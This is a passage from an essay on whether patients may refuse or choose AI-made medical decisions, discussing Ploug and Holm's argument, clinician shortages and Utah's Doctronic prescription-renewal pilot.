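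Huq suspected that the demand for a human decision was little more than an aesthetic preference. In medicine, a preference can be enough to justify refusing treatment. An adult who understands the consequences may refuse an operation because she dislikes scars, and her surgeon must respect that even if he thinks her foolish. A patient's wish for a doctor therefore carries more weight than a benefit claimant's wish for a caseworker, at least when the patient is refusing something.

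### Choosing the machine, and refusing it

If patients can refuse treatment for a poor reason, competent adults should probably be able to choose a machine over a clinician for a good one. For example, a woman who is ashamed of her drinking may tell a program what she would hide from her doctor. To choose well, though, she needs to know that the software will decide, how often it has been wrong and how to reach a person. Somebody has to measure the software's error rate before she can know it. In a crisis, she may also be unable to weigh what she is told, which is a reason to restrict some uses of therapy programs but not to forbid them all.

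Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) argue for a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI, for three reasons. Doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it. AI systems can be biased in ways that are hard to see. And a patient may reasonably worry about the long-term effects of such systems on health care and society, even if the one used in her care works well. The last reason is unusual because it lets a patient act on Weizenbaum's fear for human culture without having to prove it.

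A patient's right to refuse a machine's decision is easy to honour when the machine performs a separate task. A patient who doesn't want IDx-DR, for example, can see an ophthalmologist instead. The right is much harder to honour when the hospital has built software into every scanner and schedule, because avoiding all of it would almost require a separate hospital. A workable version would cover decisions that would otherwise reach the patient without a clinician's judgment. It would cost money, because clinics would have to keep enough doctors for the patients who refuse and give those doctors enough practice to maintain their skills. A patient who insists on a doctor who is less accurate than the machine may be harmed, but she is entitled to take that risk. Her claim on the clinic is weaker if her refusal makes other patients wait.

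All this assumes that patients can choose a clinician. An executive at Intermountain Health expects up to 40 per cent of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). By one estimate in the state's memorandum, 22 per cent of Utah adults already have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. If a man can't see a doctor before his blood pressure tablets run out, refusing Doctronic means going without them.

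A man who can't see a doctor may still be glad of the software, and a state that banned it to protect his right to a doctor would leave him with neither. Consent under these conditions can justify his own treatment, since the offer makes him better off, but it can't justify the shortage of doctors. A health system that uses the software to reach people it couldn't otherwise treat gives them an option. But if it uses the software as a reason to close the clinic, it removes the alternative that would have made their agreement a choice, and it shouldn't then cite their use of the software as evidence that they prefer it.

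Utah may be able to find out what some patients prefer. Its office recommended that Doctronic encourage each patient either to share her medical record or to accept a free video appointment with a clinician, and record the reason if she declines. A patient who turns down a free appointment within the week and renews her tablets by software has made an actual choice, which is better evidence of her preference than a survey answer about a hypothetical one. The proportion of patients who accept the appointment would show how much of the demand for the software comes from people who wanted a doctor but couldn't get one.
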